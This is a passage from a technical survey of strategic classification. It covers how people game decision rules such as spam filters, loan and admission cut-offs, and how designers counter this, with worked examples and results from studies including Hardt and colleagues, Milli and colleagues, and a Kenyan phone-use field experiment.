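Some kinds of rule can also be much easier to handle than the general case. Trachtenberg and Rosenfeld (2025) explain in *Strategic Classification with Non-Linear Classifiers* that when the rule is linear and the cost is ordinary distance, everyone who games moves straight towards the boundary. Gaming therefore shifts the boundary without changing its shape, and the designer can correct for it by raising the threshold, as in the book example.

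With a curved boundary, people move in different directions and the shape changes. If a rule accepts a disc of radius 3 and people will travel a distance of 2, it ends up accepting everyone within a radius of 5. Even a rule that accepts a single point ends up accepting a disc of radius 2, so no smaller region is possible. Neural networks can normally approximate a boundary of any shape, but Trachtenberg and Rosenfeld showed that the networks lose this ability when people move in response.

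Gaming can also make an easy learning problem impossible. In *Strategic PAC Learnability via Geometric Definability*, Filmus, Moran and colleagues (2026) constructed rules on a number line that accept only a few isolated points. The rule for the set {1, 3}, for example, accepts 1.101 and 3.101, and the rule for {2} accepts 2.01. No two rules accept the same point, so a single accepted example is enough to identify the right one. But if everyone can move by up to 1/3, people at 1⅓, 2⅓ and 3⅓ can each reach an accepted point near their own whole number whenever the rule has one there. Every possible combination of decisions for these three people then results from some rule. Extending the construction gives a class with a VC dimension of 1 before gaming and an infinite one after it. Filmus and colleagues proved that this can't happen if the rules and costs can all be described by formulas built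 from arithmetic, comparisons, exponentials and logarithms, as most rules and costs in practical use can.

### Differences from the 2011 game

Brückner and Scheffer also fix their 2011 filter first and assume a best response to it. Hardt and colleagues call this the closest earlier work. One of the two differences they point out is that the 2011 equilibrium is defined for the messages in the training sample, whereas the strategic optimum is defined for the whole population. A rule that is optimal for 400 training emails may do worse on new ones, so Hardt and colleagues had to prove a bound on how much worse their rule could do.

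The costs also differ. In the 2011 model, the cost is the squared distance between the old and new features. The 2016 theorem excludes this cost because it is the same in both directions and so isn't separable. Neither set of results includes the other, so Hardt and colleagues call them "incomparable". The 2011 method applies to linear rules, but a solver may stop at a local optimum. The 2016 guarantee is relative to every possible rule and extends to new people, but it holds only for costs under which some moves are free.

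### The test on Apontador reviews

The paper is about students and loan applicants, but its experiment is on spam. The data were 7,076 short reviews, half of them labelled as spam, from Apontador, a Brazilian social network where people recommend and review places. Hardt and colleagues used 15 of the 60 features and scaled each to a standard deviation of 1. They set the cost of each change by hand, according to how much revenue a spammer would lose by making it.

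| Change | Cost per unit | Features |
|---|---|---|
| Decrease | 1 | Web links, email addresses, phone numbers, other contact information, digits, rating of the place, number of reviews of the place |
| Increase | 1 | Followers, ratio of followers to accounts followed, two automatic text scores |
| Increase | 0.1 | Words, distinct words, capital letters, reviews posted by the user |

Removing a link to malware, for example, defeats the purpose of the message, while adding words takes a spammer almost no effort. The paper calls the exact numbers "rather arbitrary".

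Hardt and colleagues compared their rule with a linear SVM that took no account of gaming. If costs were purely linear, anyone could get the SVM to accept them at no cost. Suppose two features each cost 1 per unit and the SVM gives them weights of 2 and 1. Raising the first by 10 and lowering the second by 10 has a net cost of zero and adds 10 to the score. Their own rule would fail in the same way if its weights differed even slightly from the true costs.

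To make the comparison fairer, they simulated people whose true cost was

(1 − ε) × the linear cost + ε × the squared distance moved

with ε at 0.1 or 0.3. Their algorithm knew nothing about the squared term. They also gave it the wrong prices, by adding random noise to the list of coefficients until it pointed about 23 degrees away from the true one. They report that it still beat the SVM, even when people could afford only a small amount of gaming.

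The labels play a very small part in this rule. The assumed prices determine the weight of every feature, and the 7,076 reviews serve only to set and test the threshold. An SVM learns its weights from the labels, which is an advantage when few people game. Hardt and colleagues therefore tried a hybrid with the weights

(1 − γ) × the assumed prices + γ × the SVM's weights

and a threshold chosen by their algorithm. At γ = 1, this is the SVM with its threshold moved to allow for gaming. They found that such hybrids often gave an excellent trade-off between accuracy and resistance to gaming. In practice, this would let a company keep its existing classifier and adjust it.

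The reviews and their labels are real, but the gaming is simulated. Every simulated person responds exactly as the theory predicts, apart from errors the researchers introduced on purpose. The simulation applies the same costs to honest reviewers as to spammers, although the costs represent lost spam revenue. The experiment shows that the rule can tolerate some errors in its cost function, but it doesn't test how reviewers or students would respond to a published rule.

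### Training with gradients

The 2016 algorithm can't use a cost that isn't separable or a small number of separable costs combined, even when the designer knows it exactly. Levanon and Rosenfeld (2021), in *Strategic Classification Made Practical*, took a more flexible approach. They train a classifier in the usual way but calculate its loss on the features that people would present in response to the current weights:

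minimise, over the weights: the sum, over the training examples, of the loss on (Δ(x), y)

Here y is the true class. Gradient methods need the loss to change smoothly with the weights, but a small change in the weights can make a best response jump. With a cut-off of 150 books, a student who has 100 buys none. If the cut-off falls to 149, the same student buys 49.

Levanon and Rosenfeld smoothed these jumps by replacing the two values of f with a continuous curve in the classifier's score z:

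σ(z) = ½ × √((z/τ + 1)² + 1) − ½ × √((z/τ − 1)² + 1)

The curve rises from −1 to +1 and approaches a sudden step as τ shrinks. Its first term is convex and its second is concave. To find a person's response, the algorithm replaces the convex term with its tangent at the current point, solves this easier problem, and repeats from the new point. This usually took no more than five rounds. The solver then calculates how its answer changes with the weights, which gives the gradient for training.

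They repeated the Apontador test with the same mixture of linear and squared costs. Guessing would be right half the time.

| Classifier | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Ordinary, nobody games | 81% |
| Ordinary, people game | about 54% |
| Hardt and colleagues' rule, almost no squared cost | about 69% |
| Hardt and colleagues' rule, larger share of squared cost | falls quickly to 50% |
| Gradient-trained, squared share of 0.2 or more | about 80% |

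These results are less favourable to the 2016 rule than those its authors reported. One possible reason is that Levanon and Rosenfeld divided every feature by the square root of 15, which reduces squared distances more than linear ones and so lowers the cost of large moves. Their method also had an advantage in the comparison because it was trained on the true cost function, while the 2016 rule had to assume a linear one.

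The new method can fail too when the assumed costs are wrong. In an artificial test where the true costs were lower than the designer's estimate, accuracy was 74%, compared with about 100% for a designer who knew them. Training for the worst case over a range of possible costs raised it to 91%. In another test, people's two features were linked, so they could move only along a curve. A classifier trained on the assumption that they could move freely was right 52% of the time, far less than the 89% for one that ignored gaming. Estimating the curve from the data and training with that restriction brought accuracy to 98%.

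The method also works with neural networks, but only if the score is linear in the features people can change. Levanon and Rosenfeld trained one on the financial histories of 422 companies to predict bankruptcy, assuming that a company could alter only its latest figures. Under gaming, it was about 15 percentage points more accurate than a network trained without taking gaming into account.

*Non-Linear Strategic Classification Made Practical* (Geary, Gao and Gouk, 2026) removed this restriction. Its method searches directly for the lowest-cost change that gets a person accepted, considering only changes that cost less than 2, and calculates how that change would shift with the network's weights. When the boundary is curved, the search may miss the lowest-cost change because it finds only a local optimum.

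They tested it on nine datasets, including bank customers, credit records and house prices, again with simulated gaming. The new method was the most accurate of four on six datasets and tied for first on a seventh. Its largest gain over a network that ignored gaming was 4.75 percentage points, and several gains were within the margin of error. On a dataset about mobile phones, its accuracy was 64.5%. A simpler variant, which used the same simulated responses but ignored how they depend on the weights, reached 86.0%.

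## Decision rules designed to change incentives

The school in the earlier example stops making mistakes when it raises its cut-off from 101 books to 150, but a qualified student with 110 books then has to buy 40 more. Hardt and colleagues' objective counts only the school's accuracy, not this expense. Later researchers included the expense and asked why a school would reward books at all. People do what a rule rewards, so whoever chooses the rule can influence whether they buy books or study. Incentive design means choosing a rule for the behaviour it induces as well as for its accuracy.

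### Who pays for accuracy

Milli, Miller and colleagues (2019), in *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification*, call the expense to qualified people the social burden of a rule:

social burden = the average, over people who truly qualify, of the lowest cost of reaching features that the rule accepts

The measure includes qualified people who would give up rather than do what it takes to be approved, so it doesn't require predicting what anyone will do. It leaves out unqualified people, because getting a loan they can't repay may harm them.

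The table applies the definition to the five students from the earlier example. Those with 110 and 160 books qualify, and those with 40, 60 and 100 don't.

| Published cut-off | Wrong decisions | Cost to the student with 110 books | Social burden |
|---|---|---|---|
| 101 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 125 | 1 | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| 150 | 0 | 1.60 | 0.80 |

Milli and colleagues proved that this trade-off holds generally if the cost of changing features depends on how the change affects a person's apparent chance of being qualified. Any rise in that chance must have a cost, which grows with the size of the rise, while lowering the chance costs nothing. Every rule is then equivalent to a threshold on that chance. A 50% threshold is the most accurate if nobody games, but if people do, any more accurate threshold also has a higher social burden. Under gaming, accuracy peaks at the threshold that a leader in a Stackelberg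 game would choose, and the burden never falls as the threshold rises.

A designer can also choose an intermediate threshold. Milli and colleagues give the example of an organisation distributing aid after a disaster. The people who most need help may find it very hard to change their features, which is a reason to avoid a strict rule, but false claims use up supplies that others need. Milli and colleagues also found that the Nash equilibria of their model form a range of thresholds with the leader's threshold at the top, so every other equilibrium puts a lower burden on qualified people.

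The burden can fall more heavily on one group. Suppose the qualified members of two groups have the same features, but every change costs group B 1.5 times as much as group A. If group A's burdens are those in the table, group B's burden is 0.45 at a cut-off of 125 and 1.20 at 150, so the gap between the groups grows from 0.15 to 0.40 as the school becomes more accurate. Subsidies may not solve the problem. Milli and colleagues cite a related model in which paying part of the disadvantaged group's costs can make everyone worse off.

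A gap can also arise when costs are equal, if qualified members of one group look less qualified on paper. For example, an employer may treat grammatical errors in a job application as a sign of carelessness, but a careful applicant who isn't a native speaker may make them too.

Milli and colleagues looked for such a gap in 301,536 American credit scores, rescaled to run from 0 to 100. Lenders typically require a score of 58 on this scale for their best rates. The data also recorded whether each person had fallen at least 90 days behind on a debt over the following 18 to 24 months. Black borrowers who repaid tended to have lower scores than white borrowers who repaid. Assuming that each extra point costs everyone the same, the researchers found that the gap between the two groups' burdens widened as the cut-off rose. It widened faster when they assumed that a point costs Black borrowers more,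 which they considered plausible because of the wage gap.

The difference in scores comes from real data, but nobody measured how hard it is to raise a score, so the study supports a claim about the direction of the effect but not its size. It also treats every rise in a score as gaming, even though someone who raises their score by paying off debt may have become a safer borrower. Milli and colleagues accept that society might tolerate some burden on qualified people if the rule also helped unqualified people improve.

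### Getting a student to study

Kleinberg and Raghavan (2018), in *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?*, treat gaming and improvement as competing uses of the same effort. In their main example, a student has a fixed amount of time and can study, cheat on a test or copy homework answers from the internet. The teacher sees only the two scores:

test score = f_T(α₁ × hours cheating + α₂ × hours studying)

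homework score = f_W(α₃ × hours copying + α₄ × hours studying)

The functions f_T and f_W always rise with effort, though each extra hour may add less than the one before. The teacher announces how much each score will count, and the student divides the time to get the highest grade.

Suppose an hour of cheating adds 3 points to the test score, an hour of copying adds 3 to the homework score, and an hour of studying adds 2 to each. Studying raises either score more slowly, but it raises both. The table shows how much an hour of each activity adds to the final grade.

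| Weight on test / homework | Studying | Cheating | Copying |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% / 0% | 2 | 3 | 0 |
| 50% / 50% | 2 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 20% / 80% | 2 | 0.6 | 2.4 |

A student who wants the best grade will spend every hour studying if the test counts for between one-third and two-thirds of it. In general, the teacher can find weights that make studying the best choice exactly when

α₂/α₁ + α₄/α₃ ≥ 1

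The left-hand side is the time a student would need to get the benefit of one hour of studying by cheating and copying instead. In the example, it is 2/3 + 2/3 hours, or 80 minutes. If cheating and copying each added 5 points an hour, it would be 2/5 + 2/5 hours, or 48 minutes. The student could then get the same scores dishonestly and use the remaining 12 minutes to raise them further.

No formula can fix this, however complicated, as long as higher scores never lower the grade and the student can always raise it by improving some score. Kleinberg and Raghavan also proved that simple weights work whenever any such formula does. Their proof starts with a linear programme that finds the least effort that can replace an hour of studying without lowering any score. Its dual, a second problem with the same optimal value, is to choose weights that make an hour of studying as valuable as possible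 while no activity is worth more than 1 per hour. If replacing an hour of studying takes at least an hour, both problems have the value 1, so some weights make an hour of studying worth 1 and an hour of anything else worth no more. Diminishing returns can change which weights work, but not whether such weights exist.

The result covers any mixture of activities that the teacher wants to encourage, and an efficient algorithm finds suitable weights if they exist. But when the teacher would accept many different mixtures, finding the best one that some rule can induce is NP-hard in general.

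The model assumes that the teacher knows how much each activity raises each score, that the student responds perfectly, and that the grade rises steadily, so a higher score always helps the student. *Incentivizing Desirable Effort Profiles in Strategic Classification* (2025) extends the approach to rules that accept or reject people, who may not fully know the rule or how their actions affect their features.

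### Raising quality across a population

A rule that motivates one student may do nothing for another. In *Maximizing Welfare with Incentive-Aware Evaluation Mechanisms*, Haghtalab, Immorlica and colleagues (2020) look for the rule that most raises average true quality among people who start with different features. The rule's designer knows how quality depends on all the features but can see only some of them.

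For a score that rises steadily, the best linear rule is the true quality formula projected onto the visible features. Suppose the formula for a driver's safety gives gentle braking a weight of 3, training 2 and alertness 4. All three are equally hard to change, but the insurer can't observe alertness. The insurer should then weight braking and training 3 to 2. These weights don't depend on how safe drivers are to begin with, so the insurer needs no data about them.

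The insurer would need such data to set a cut-off for a discount. Drivers just below the cut-off have a reason to improve, but those who already qualify or are too far below it don't. The 3-to-2 formula could leave very few people near the cut-off. Another set of weights might then lead to more improvement, even though it measures safety less well. Haghtalab and colleagues gave an algorithm that achieves at least about a quarter of the greatest possible improvement. It requires some random noise in people's features and a separate tool for finding dense clusters of people.

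### Why improvement is a causal question

Both models assume that the designer already knows which changes make people better. Miller, Milli and Hardt (2019) argue in *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise* that a designer can't avoid needing this knowledge. In their example, a software company notices that good engineers tend to contribute to open-source projects. A hiring rule that rewards contributions will improve the applicants if contributing makes people better engineers. If skilled people simply enjoy contributing, the rule will produce more contributions but no more skill. The company's past data could look the same in both cases.

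They define the improvement that a rule f produces as

I(f) = average true quality after people respond to f − average true quality before

If I(f) is positive, the rule encourages improvement, and otherwise it encourages gaming. The first term is counterfactual, because it depends on what a person's skill would have been if they had made more contributions.

Miller and colleagues then proved that designing such rules is at least as hard as finding out what causes what. Imagine a program that takes any data and any manipulation costs and either returns a rule that produces improvement or reports that none exists. Someone could use it to discover whether contributions cause skill, as follows:

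1. Tell the program that the aim is to improve skill.
2. Set the costs so that people can change only their contributions.
3. If the program returns a rule, contributions cause skill. If it reports that no rule exists, they don't.

Repeating this for every pair of directly linked variables would reveal the direction of every causal link. Observational data alone isn't generally enough to determine these directions, so the program must use causal knowledge from another source. The proof assumes that whenever one variable causes another, some change to the first can raise the second on average. Miller and colleagues stress that incentive design is still possible. A company can run experiments to learn what causes what, but fitting a classifier to old records isn't enough.

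The same argument applies to the costs in the social-burden model if they are meant to reflect how much each change raises a person's true quality, because a designer can't construct such costs without knowing which changes raise it.

Restricting a decision rule to features that cause quality can rule out good incentives. An exam score doesn't cause knowledge, yet an exam encourages learning if studying is the easiest way to raise the score. Miller and colleagues give a formal example in which the rule uses only a feature that has no effect on quality. People still improve, because changing that feature together with one that does affect quality is easier than changing it alone. The behavior a rule encourages therefore depends on how difficult different changes are for people, as well as on which features cause quality.

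### When people end up better off

In the social-burden model, a stricter rule can only hurt the people it is applied to, because nothing they do changes whether they qualify. *The Role of Causal Features in Strategic Classification for Robustness and Alignment* (Góis, Hegde and colleagues, 2026) studies a model in which some features affect the outcome. In its loan example, earning more makes an applicant more likely to repay. Education only predicts repayment, because both depend on social background, so getting a degree to satisfy the bank does not make an applicant more likely to repay.

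Suppose background makes repayment uncertain only within some range of incomes. Everyone below the range defaults, everyone above it repays, and everyone inside it can raise their income above it. A bank that requires an income at the top of the range will make no errors, because everyone who meets the requirement, including those who raised their income to do so, will repay. Góis and colleagues proved that such a rule exists under conditions of this kind, and that it remains perfect if people become willing to put in even more effort. If background affects repayment at every income, the rule loses some useful information by ignoring education. Its expected loss is still bounded, whereas a rule that uses education can do arbitrarily badly once people respond to it.

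Applicants who care only about getting a loan do worse when the bank starts to anticipate their behaviour, because fewer meet the stricter requirement and those who do may spend more. But a loan that ends in default also harms the borrower. If acceptance is worth δ and a wrong acceptance later costs the borrower δ₂, people gain on average when

δ₂ > (average extra spending + δ × share who lose acceptance) / share who avoid a wrong acceptance

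For example, suppose acceptance is worth 1 and the stricter rule raises average spending by 0.06. Suppose it also leads 20% of applicants to switch from gaming to real improvement, and turns away 10% who would have defaulted and 5% who would have repaid. The threshold for δ₂ is then (0.06 + 0.15) / 0.30 = 0.7. People gain overall if the harm from a default is at least 70% of the benefit from the loan, although the 5% who would have repaid are still worse off.

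Góis and colleagues tested the theory on simulated applicants and on data in which one feature was real and the rest were simulated. Their results show that the social burden isn't inevitable. Whether real borrowers would benefit depends on how many can raise their incomes and how badly a default hurts them, and they didn't measure either.

### Giving manipulable data less weight

A designer can benefit from discouraging gaming even if every response to the rule is pure gaming. *Improving Information from Manipulable Data* (Frankel and Kartik, 2019) shows that a rule can become more accurate when it gives the data less weight than they seem to justify.

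In their model, each person has a natural level η, which the designer wants to estimate, and a gaming ability γ. The designer sees x and applies the rule

decision = β × x + a constant

People respond to the weight β by presenting

x = η + m × β × γ

where m measures how easy x is to manipulate in general. If everyone had the same γ, lowering the constant would cancel the gaming, as in Hennessy and Goodhart's model. But when abilities differ, a high x may belong to a strong candidate or a skilled gamer. A larger β makes these harder to tell apart.

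A designer who ignores gaming might start with a β of 1, see that the data have become less reliable, and re-estimate the weight. Repeating this may lead to a fixed point, where the weight in use is also the best weight for the data it produces. In Frankel and Kartik's example, the fixed point is 0.7, but a weight of about 0.6 gives the smallest total error, which is the average squared difference between the decision and η. The table reconstructs the example, assuming η and γ are normally distributed and unrelated, with variances of 1 for η and 0.875 for m × γ.

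| Weight β in use | Best weight for the resulting data | Error from poor information | Error from using the wrong weight | Total error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.53 | 0.47 | 0.41 | 0.88 |
| 0.7 | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0 | 0.30 |
| 0.6 | 0.76 | 0.24 | 0.03 | 0.27 |
| 0.4 | 0.88 | 0.12 | 0.26 | 0.38 |

Near the fixed point, a small reduction in the weight has almost no direct effect on accuracy, because 0.7 is the best weight for the data and error rises slowly near its minimum. The improvement in the data outweighs this small loss, so the designer gains overall. If the weight falls too far, the rule makes too little use of the better data.

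The lower weight helps only if the designer sticks to it. Once people have responded to a weight of 0.6, switching to 0.76 would be more accurate, but if people expect the switch, they will game more and the advantage will disappear. Competition makes the lower weight harder to keep. A bank that gives credit data too little weight will lose out to rivals that use the data fully, so Frankel and Kartik suggest that a market may settle at the fixed point unless a government intervenes. A search engine with a dominant position is better able to commit.

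### Measuring manipulation costs in Kenya

Most of these models take as given how hard it is for people to change their behavior. In *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning*, Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2020) measured this in a field experiment with 1,557 people in Kenya. They built a smartphone app that recorded how participants used their phones and paid them based on that use. The app imitated digital lenders, which use phone records to decide how much someone can borrow. Some borrowers already change how they use their phones to raise their limits.

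The researchers first recorded ordinary phone use. Each week they then randomly assigned participants either to a control group or to be paid for changing one behaviour, such as making more calls or receiving fewer texts. They used the size of the response to estimate the cost of changing each behaviour. The model assumes that changing a behaviour by n units costs ½ × C × n², so someone who earns p per unit changes it by p/C. If a payment of 10 shillings per call leads people to make 5 more calls a week, C is 2. The full model also accounts for behaviours that are easier to change together and people who are better at gaming than others.

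Outgoing calls and texts were easier to manipulate than incoming ones, and texts were easier than calls. Participants also found it harder to change complicated measures, such as how much the length of their calls varied, than simple ones, such as the average length.

Björkegren and colleagues used these costs to build rules that predict a person's income, intelligence-test score and other characteristics. Like Levanon and Rosenfeld's classifier, their rules use the weights that will fit best after people respond, whereas an ordinary regression uses those that best fit past behaviour. This moves weight from behaviours that are easy to change to harder ones. The designer can also include the social burden in the objective by adding a penalty for the effort people spend on gaming.

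They compared several methods in a simulation designed to show how the usual ones can fail. One behaviour was by far the best predictor but also the easiest to change, and some people were ten times as good at gaming as others.

| Method | Squared error, nobody games | Squared error, people game |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary regression | 0.27 | 3,961 |
| Retrained once after gaming | 3.3 | 626 |
| Retrained 1,000 times on all past data | 9.2 | 1.96 |
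| Built on the true costs | 9.2 | 1.94 |
| Built on badly estimated costs | 6.9 | 10.8 |

Retraining worked almost as well as knowing the costs only after people had responded to a thousand different rules. When each new rule used only the latest data, the weights kept swinging back and forth, much as the filters did in the repeated rounds of the 2004 spam experiment.

The researchers tested the rules by offering participants rewards for looking like a particular type of person, such as up to 1,000 Kenyan shillings if the app guessed that they were high earners. They also randomly varied how much they told participants about the rule. Making the rules transparent reduced the performance of standard methods by 23% on average, compared with about 8% for rules built on the measured costs. A lender or government that has to explain its decisions could therefore avoid much of the loss in accuracy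 by measuring these costs first. *Manipulation-Robust Prediction* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2025), a revised version of the paper, again describes the rules as stable under manipulation even when fully transparent.

This is much stronger evidence than a simulated best response, because the participants chose for themselves how to game the rules. But they were playing for small rewards over a short period, and someone who needs a loan might try harder or get help. The experiment also measured how hard it was to change phone use in only one population, so a designer elsewhere would have to measure this again. It tested only resistance to gaming. The model excludes behaviours that affect the true value, so it can't show whether a rule would help people earn more.

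### Legitimate rules and people who can improve

Incentive design gives the decision-maker a great deal of authority, because the decision-maker chooses which responses count as improvement. Miller and colleagues acknowledge that the word "gaming" usually expresses the decision-maker's view of what is bad. They cite the argument that people may have a legitimate interest in controlling how a system treats them, even when their actions improve nothing that the decision-maker measures.

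Kleinberg and Raghavan describe a case from the political scientist Virginia Eubanks in which a rule may encourage harmful behaviour. A tool that assesses the risk of child neglect counts a family's past use of public services, including food stamps and public housing, so parents who know this may avoid help their children need. Making the tool harder to game would not necessarily make it better for those families.

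The approach also assumes that the people a rule rejects could improve enough to merit acceptance. Góis and colleagues' perfect rule works only if everyone in the uncertain range is able to improve. For someone who can't, a higher requirement only makes acceptance harder. Naggita (2026), in *Shaping Human-AI Interactions to Provide Improvement Pathways and Balance Competing Objectives*, studies a setting where people can both improve and game, and looks for rules that reward improvement and penalise gaming.

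This model fits spam and fraud poorly. Rewording an unwanted advertisement doesn't make it wanted, and someone using stolen account details can't become the rightful owner by behaving more like one. The classifier's designer therefore has no useful effort to reward and can only make evasion harder or less profitable. Social burden still matters, because a stricter spam filter may force a newsletter publisher to rewrite honest messages, and a stricter fraud check may make the real account holder prove their identity again.

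## Motives and costs: how the approaches differ

A spammer wants a filter to make a mistake. A loan applicant wants to be accepted, whether or not that would be a mistake, and the adversary in robustness research wants every input misclassified. These motives call for different decision rules even when the data and the cost of changing it are the same.

### One population under four assumptions

Suppose three bad cases sit on a line at 1, 2 and 3, and four good ones at 4, 5, 6 and 7. The designer announces a whole-number cut-off and accepts every case at or above it. Moving a case costs 1 per unit and acceptance is worth 2.5, so someone who wants a case accepted will move it up by up to two units, but not by three.

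The table counts errors under each assumption about who moves. In the last column, an adversary may push each case up to 2.5 units in whichever direction causes an error.

| Cut-off | Nobody moves | Only bad cases seek acceptance | Every case seeks acceptance | Every case is pushed toward error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (accept all) | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 4 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 5 |
| 5 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 5 |
| 6 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 4 |
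| 7 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 4 |

If nobody moves, a cut-off of 4 makes no errors.

If only the bad cases move, as in the 2004 spam model, those at 2 and 3 can both reach 4. A cut-off of 5 keeps out the case at 2 but flags the good case at 4. A cut-off of 6 keeps out every bad case but flags two good ones. No other choice of which positions to accept gives fewer than two errors.

If the two sides choose simultaneously, no cut-off is stable. If the cut-off is 4, the bad cases at 2 and 3 move to 4, so the designer does better with 5. If the cut-off is 5, the case at 3 still gains by moving but the case at 2 does not move, and the designer does better by going back to 4. Every other cut-off also gives one side a reason to change, so an equilibrium would require at least one side to choose at random.

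If every case seeks acceptance, as in strategic classification, a cut-off of 6 produces no errors. The good cases at 4 and 5 incur costs of 2 and 1 to reach it, for a total of 3 and a social burden of 0.75 per good case.

Against the adversary, the best rule accepts everything and misclassifies all three bad cases. To classify even the bad case at 1 correctly, the designer would have to flag every position up to 3.5. The adversary could then push the good cases at 4, 5 and 6 into the flagged region, causing at least three errors.

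The bad cases have the same reach in the last three columns, but the good cases behave differently. A cut-off of 6 makes two errors if the good cases stay where they are, none if they move up and four if they are pushed down. A designer choosing between these approaches therefore needs to know how both honest and dishonest people will behave.

### Was the 2004 game zero-sum?

Hardt and colleagues group the 2004 spam filter by Dalvi and colleagues with zero-sum games, but the payoffs in its experiments aren't zero-sum. The table lists these payoffs for a penalty of 10, before any deduction for disguising spam.

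| Outcome | Filter | Spammer | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spam accepted | −1 | 20 | 19 |
| Spam flagged | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Legitimate message accepted | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Legitimate message flagged | −10 | 0 | −10 |

In a zero-sum game, the players' payoffs add up to zero in every outcome. Rescaling the payoffs would not make the game between spammer and filter zero-sum, because only the filter's payoff depends on how legitimate mail is classified. Disguising spam also lowers the spammer's payoff without raising the filter's.

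Hardt and colleagues' underlying objection is that a good student and a good college both benefit when the college admits the student. In the 2004 model, the spammer never gains from a correct decision, so it would still be a poor model of admissions. The zero-sum description does fit Globerson and Roweis's deletion game and Mądry and colleagues' adversarial training objective.

### Opponents who want particular errors

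With two classes, an opponent can want only two kinds of error. With ten classes there are 90, and adversarial training treats all of them as equally attractive to the attacker. Ehrenberg and colleagues replace this assumption with a table of utilities u(y, y′), which gives the opponent's benefit when the classifier assigns an input of class y to class y′. The opponent chooses the change δ with the highest utility within a perturbation budget. The designer lists the utility tables that seem plausible, and trains against the worst of them:

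minimise, over classifiers f: the maximum, over plausible tables u, of the average loss on (x + δ_u, y)

If the list contains every table with entries between 0 and 1, the objective is that of ordinary adversarial training, because the worst opponent is one who gains from every error. It becomes ordinary training if the only table on the list is all zeros, since nobody then attacks.

The researchers first measured how much accuracy adversarial training sacrifices when the opponent is less hostile than the training assumes. On CIFAR-10, an adversarially trained network classified 45.5% of images correctly against an opponent who wanted any error. Against opponents who wanted one particular wrong answer for each class, its accuracy averaged 69.9% and ranged from 59.8% to 77.3%. With no attack, its accuracy was 79.8%, compared with 93.1% for an ordinary network.

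When the designer knew exactly which wrong answers the opponent wanted, training against that opponent raised accuracy by at least 6 percentage points on average at every level of difficulty, and by up to 10 against the weakest opponents. The gains were largest when the opponent wanted to have an animal classified as a vehicle or the reverse. Such errors are hard to cause within the budget, so the designer can train the network to resist them and ignore easier errors that this opponent doesn't want.

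The researchers also tested designers who knew less about the opponent's goal. They divided the classes into types, such as animals and vehicles in CIFAR-10, and assumed the designer knew only whether the opponent wanted an error within a type or across types. The table gives results for one network design on CIFAR-10 and on GTSRB, a collection of road signs in 43 classes. Each cell shows accuracy with no attack, against the worst opponent of the stated kind, and against an opponent who wants any error.

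| Images and opponent | Trained for this kind of opponent | Adversarially trained |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, within a type | 78.9 / 52.5 / 40.7 | 79.8 / 49.6 / 45.5 |
| CIFAR-10, across types | 85.1 / 73.4 / 33.4 | 79.8 / 67.4 / 45.5 |
| Road signs, within a type | 92.0 / 64.9 / 61.7 | 90.9 / 55.4 / 53.9 |
| Road signs, across types | 92.0 / 79.1 / 49.0 | 90.9 / 73.0 / 53.9 |

Knowing the kind of opponent gained the designer between 3 and 10 percentage points, but being wrong about it could lose more. The CIFAR-10 network trained against an opponent who wanted errors across types gained 6 points against that opponent and lost 12 against one who wanted any error. The designer can hedge by sometimes training against other opponents, chosen at random. Even full hedging gave less protection than adversarial training when the designer had assumed a single target for each class and the opponent's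 true targets could be anything.

The third row is an exception, since the specialised network did better against every opponent. This may be because even unrestricted attacks usually produce errors within a type, so training for those errors covers most of what the adversary does.

The researchers assigned all of these motives themselves. The experiments measure how useful correct knowledge of an opponent would be, but they don't show what people who tamper with road signs want.

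### Preferences that differ from person to person

Sundaram and colleagues join the motives in a different way, by giving each person a number r for how much they want to be accepted. A person with features x presents the z that maximises

r × [1 if the rule accepts z, otherwise 0] − cost of moving from x to z

A negative r means the person would rather be flagged. The paper's example is COVID-19 testing early in the pandemic. People who could work from home and had paid leave often wanted a test, while some people on low incomes without leave preferred not to be tested, because a positive result could mean lost wages.

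In the seven-case example, strategic classification sets r to 2.5 for everyone. The spam model sets it to 2.5 for bad cases and 0 for good cases, and the adversarial model sets it to 2.5 for bad cases and −2.5 for good cases. Adversarial robustness is therefore a special case of this framework. A person for whom being misclassified is worth 2.5 causes the same errors as an adversary with a budget of 2.5, except for ties at the limit.

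To work out how much data a designer needs, Sundaram and colleagues use the VC dimension of a class of rules after people have responded to them, which they call the strategic VC dimension. If the dimension is d, the number of training examples needed to come within ε of the best rule in the class, with probability 1 − δ, grows at most in proportion to

[d × log(d/ε) + log(1/δ)] / ε²

If a given change costs everyone the same, the strategic VC dimension of linear rules on n features is at most n + 1, the same as their ordinary VC dimension. This holds for any mixture of preferences, so a designer who models people with varied motives instead of an adversary needs no more data in the worst case. If the cost of a change can differ arbitrarily from person to person, the dimension is infinite even with two features, and no amount of data is guaranteed to be enough.

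Adversaries are easier to handle computationally. Sundaram and colleagues show that a designer can fit a linear rule in polynomial time if every bad person wants to be accepted and every good person wants to be flagged. When a given change costs everyone the same, it is enough that bad people want acceptance more than good people do. Slightly more general versions of either case are NP-hard.

The reason is easier to see from what the designer requires of each person. Let R be the most that a person can change their score under a given rule:

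- bad person seeking acceptance: score + R < threshold
- good person pushed toward being flagged: score − R ≥ threshold
- good person seeking acceptance: score + R ≥ threshold

If two sets of weights both satisfy one of the first two conditions, their average satisfies it too, which makes the search convex. This isn't always true of the last condition. Suppose a good applicant has a feature value of 0 and can move it by 1 in either direction. One rule gives the feature a weight of 1, another gives it −1, and both have a threshold of 0.5. The applicant can pass either rule by moving the right way. But the average of the two weights is 0, so nobody could reach the threshold. Letting good applicants change their features to pass can improve a rule's accuracy, but it makes the best rule harder to find.

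### What each model charges for a change

The approaches also differ in the cost they assign to manipulation. In the last column of the table below, moving one feature by one unit costs 1 wherever the model assigns a cost.

| Model | Cost of changing x to y | Cost of moving two units |
|---|---|---|
| Additive (Dalvi and colleagues) | Sum of a separate price for each feature's change | Set separately for each pair of values |
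| Weighted linear (Lowd and Meek) | Sum of a_i × the size of each change | 2 |
| Deletion count (Globerson and Roweis) | Free for up to K deletions, otherwise impossible | Not applicable |
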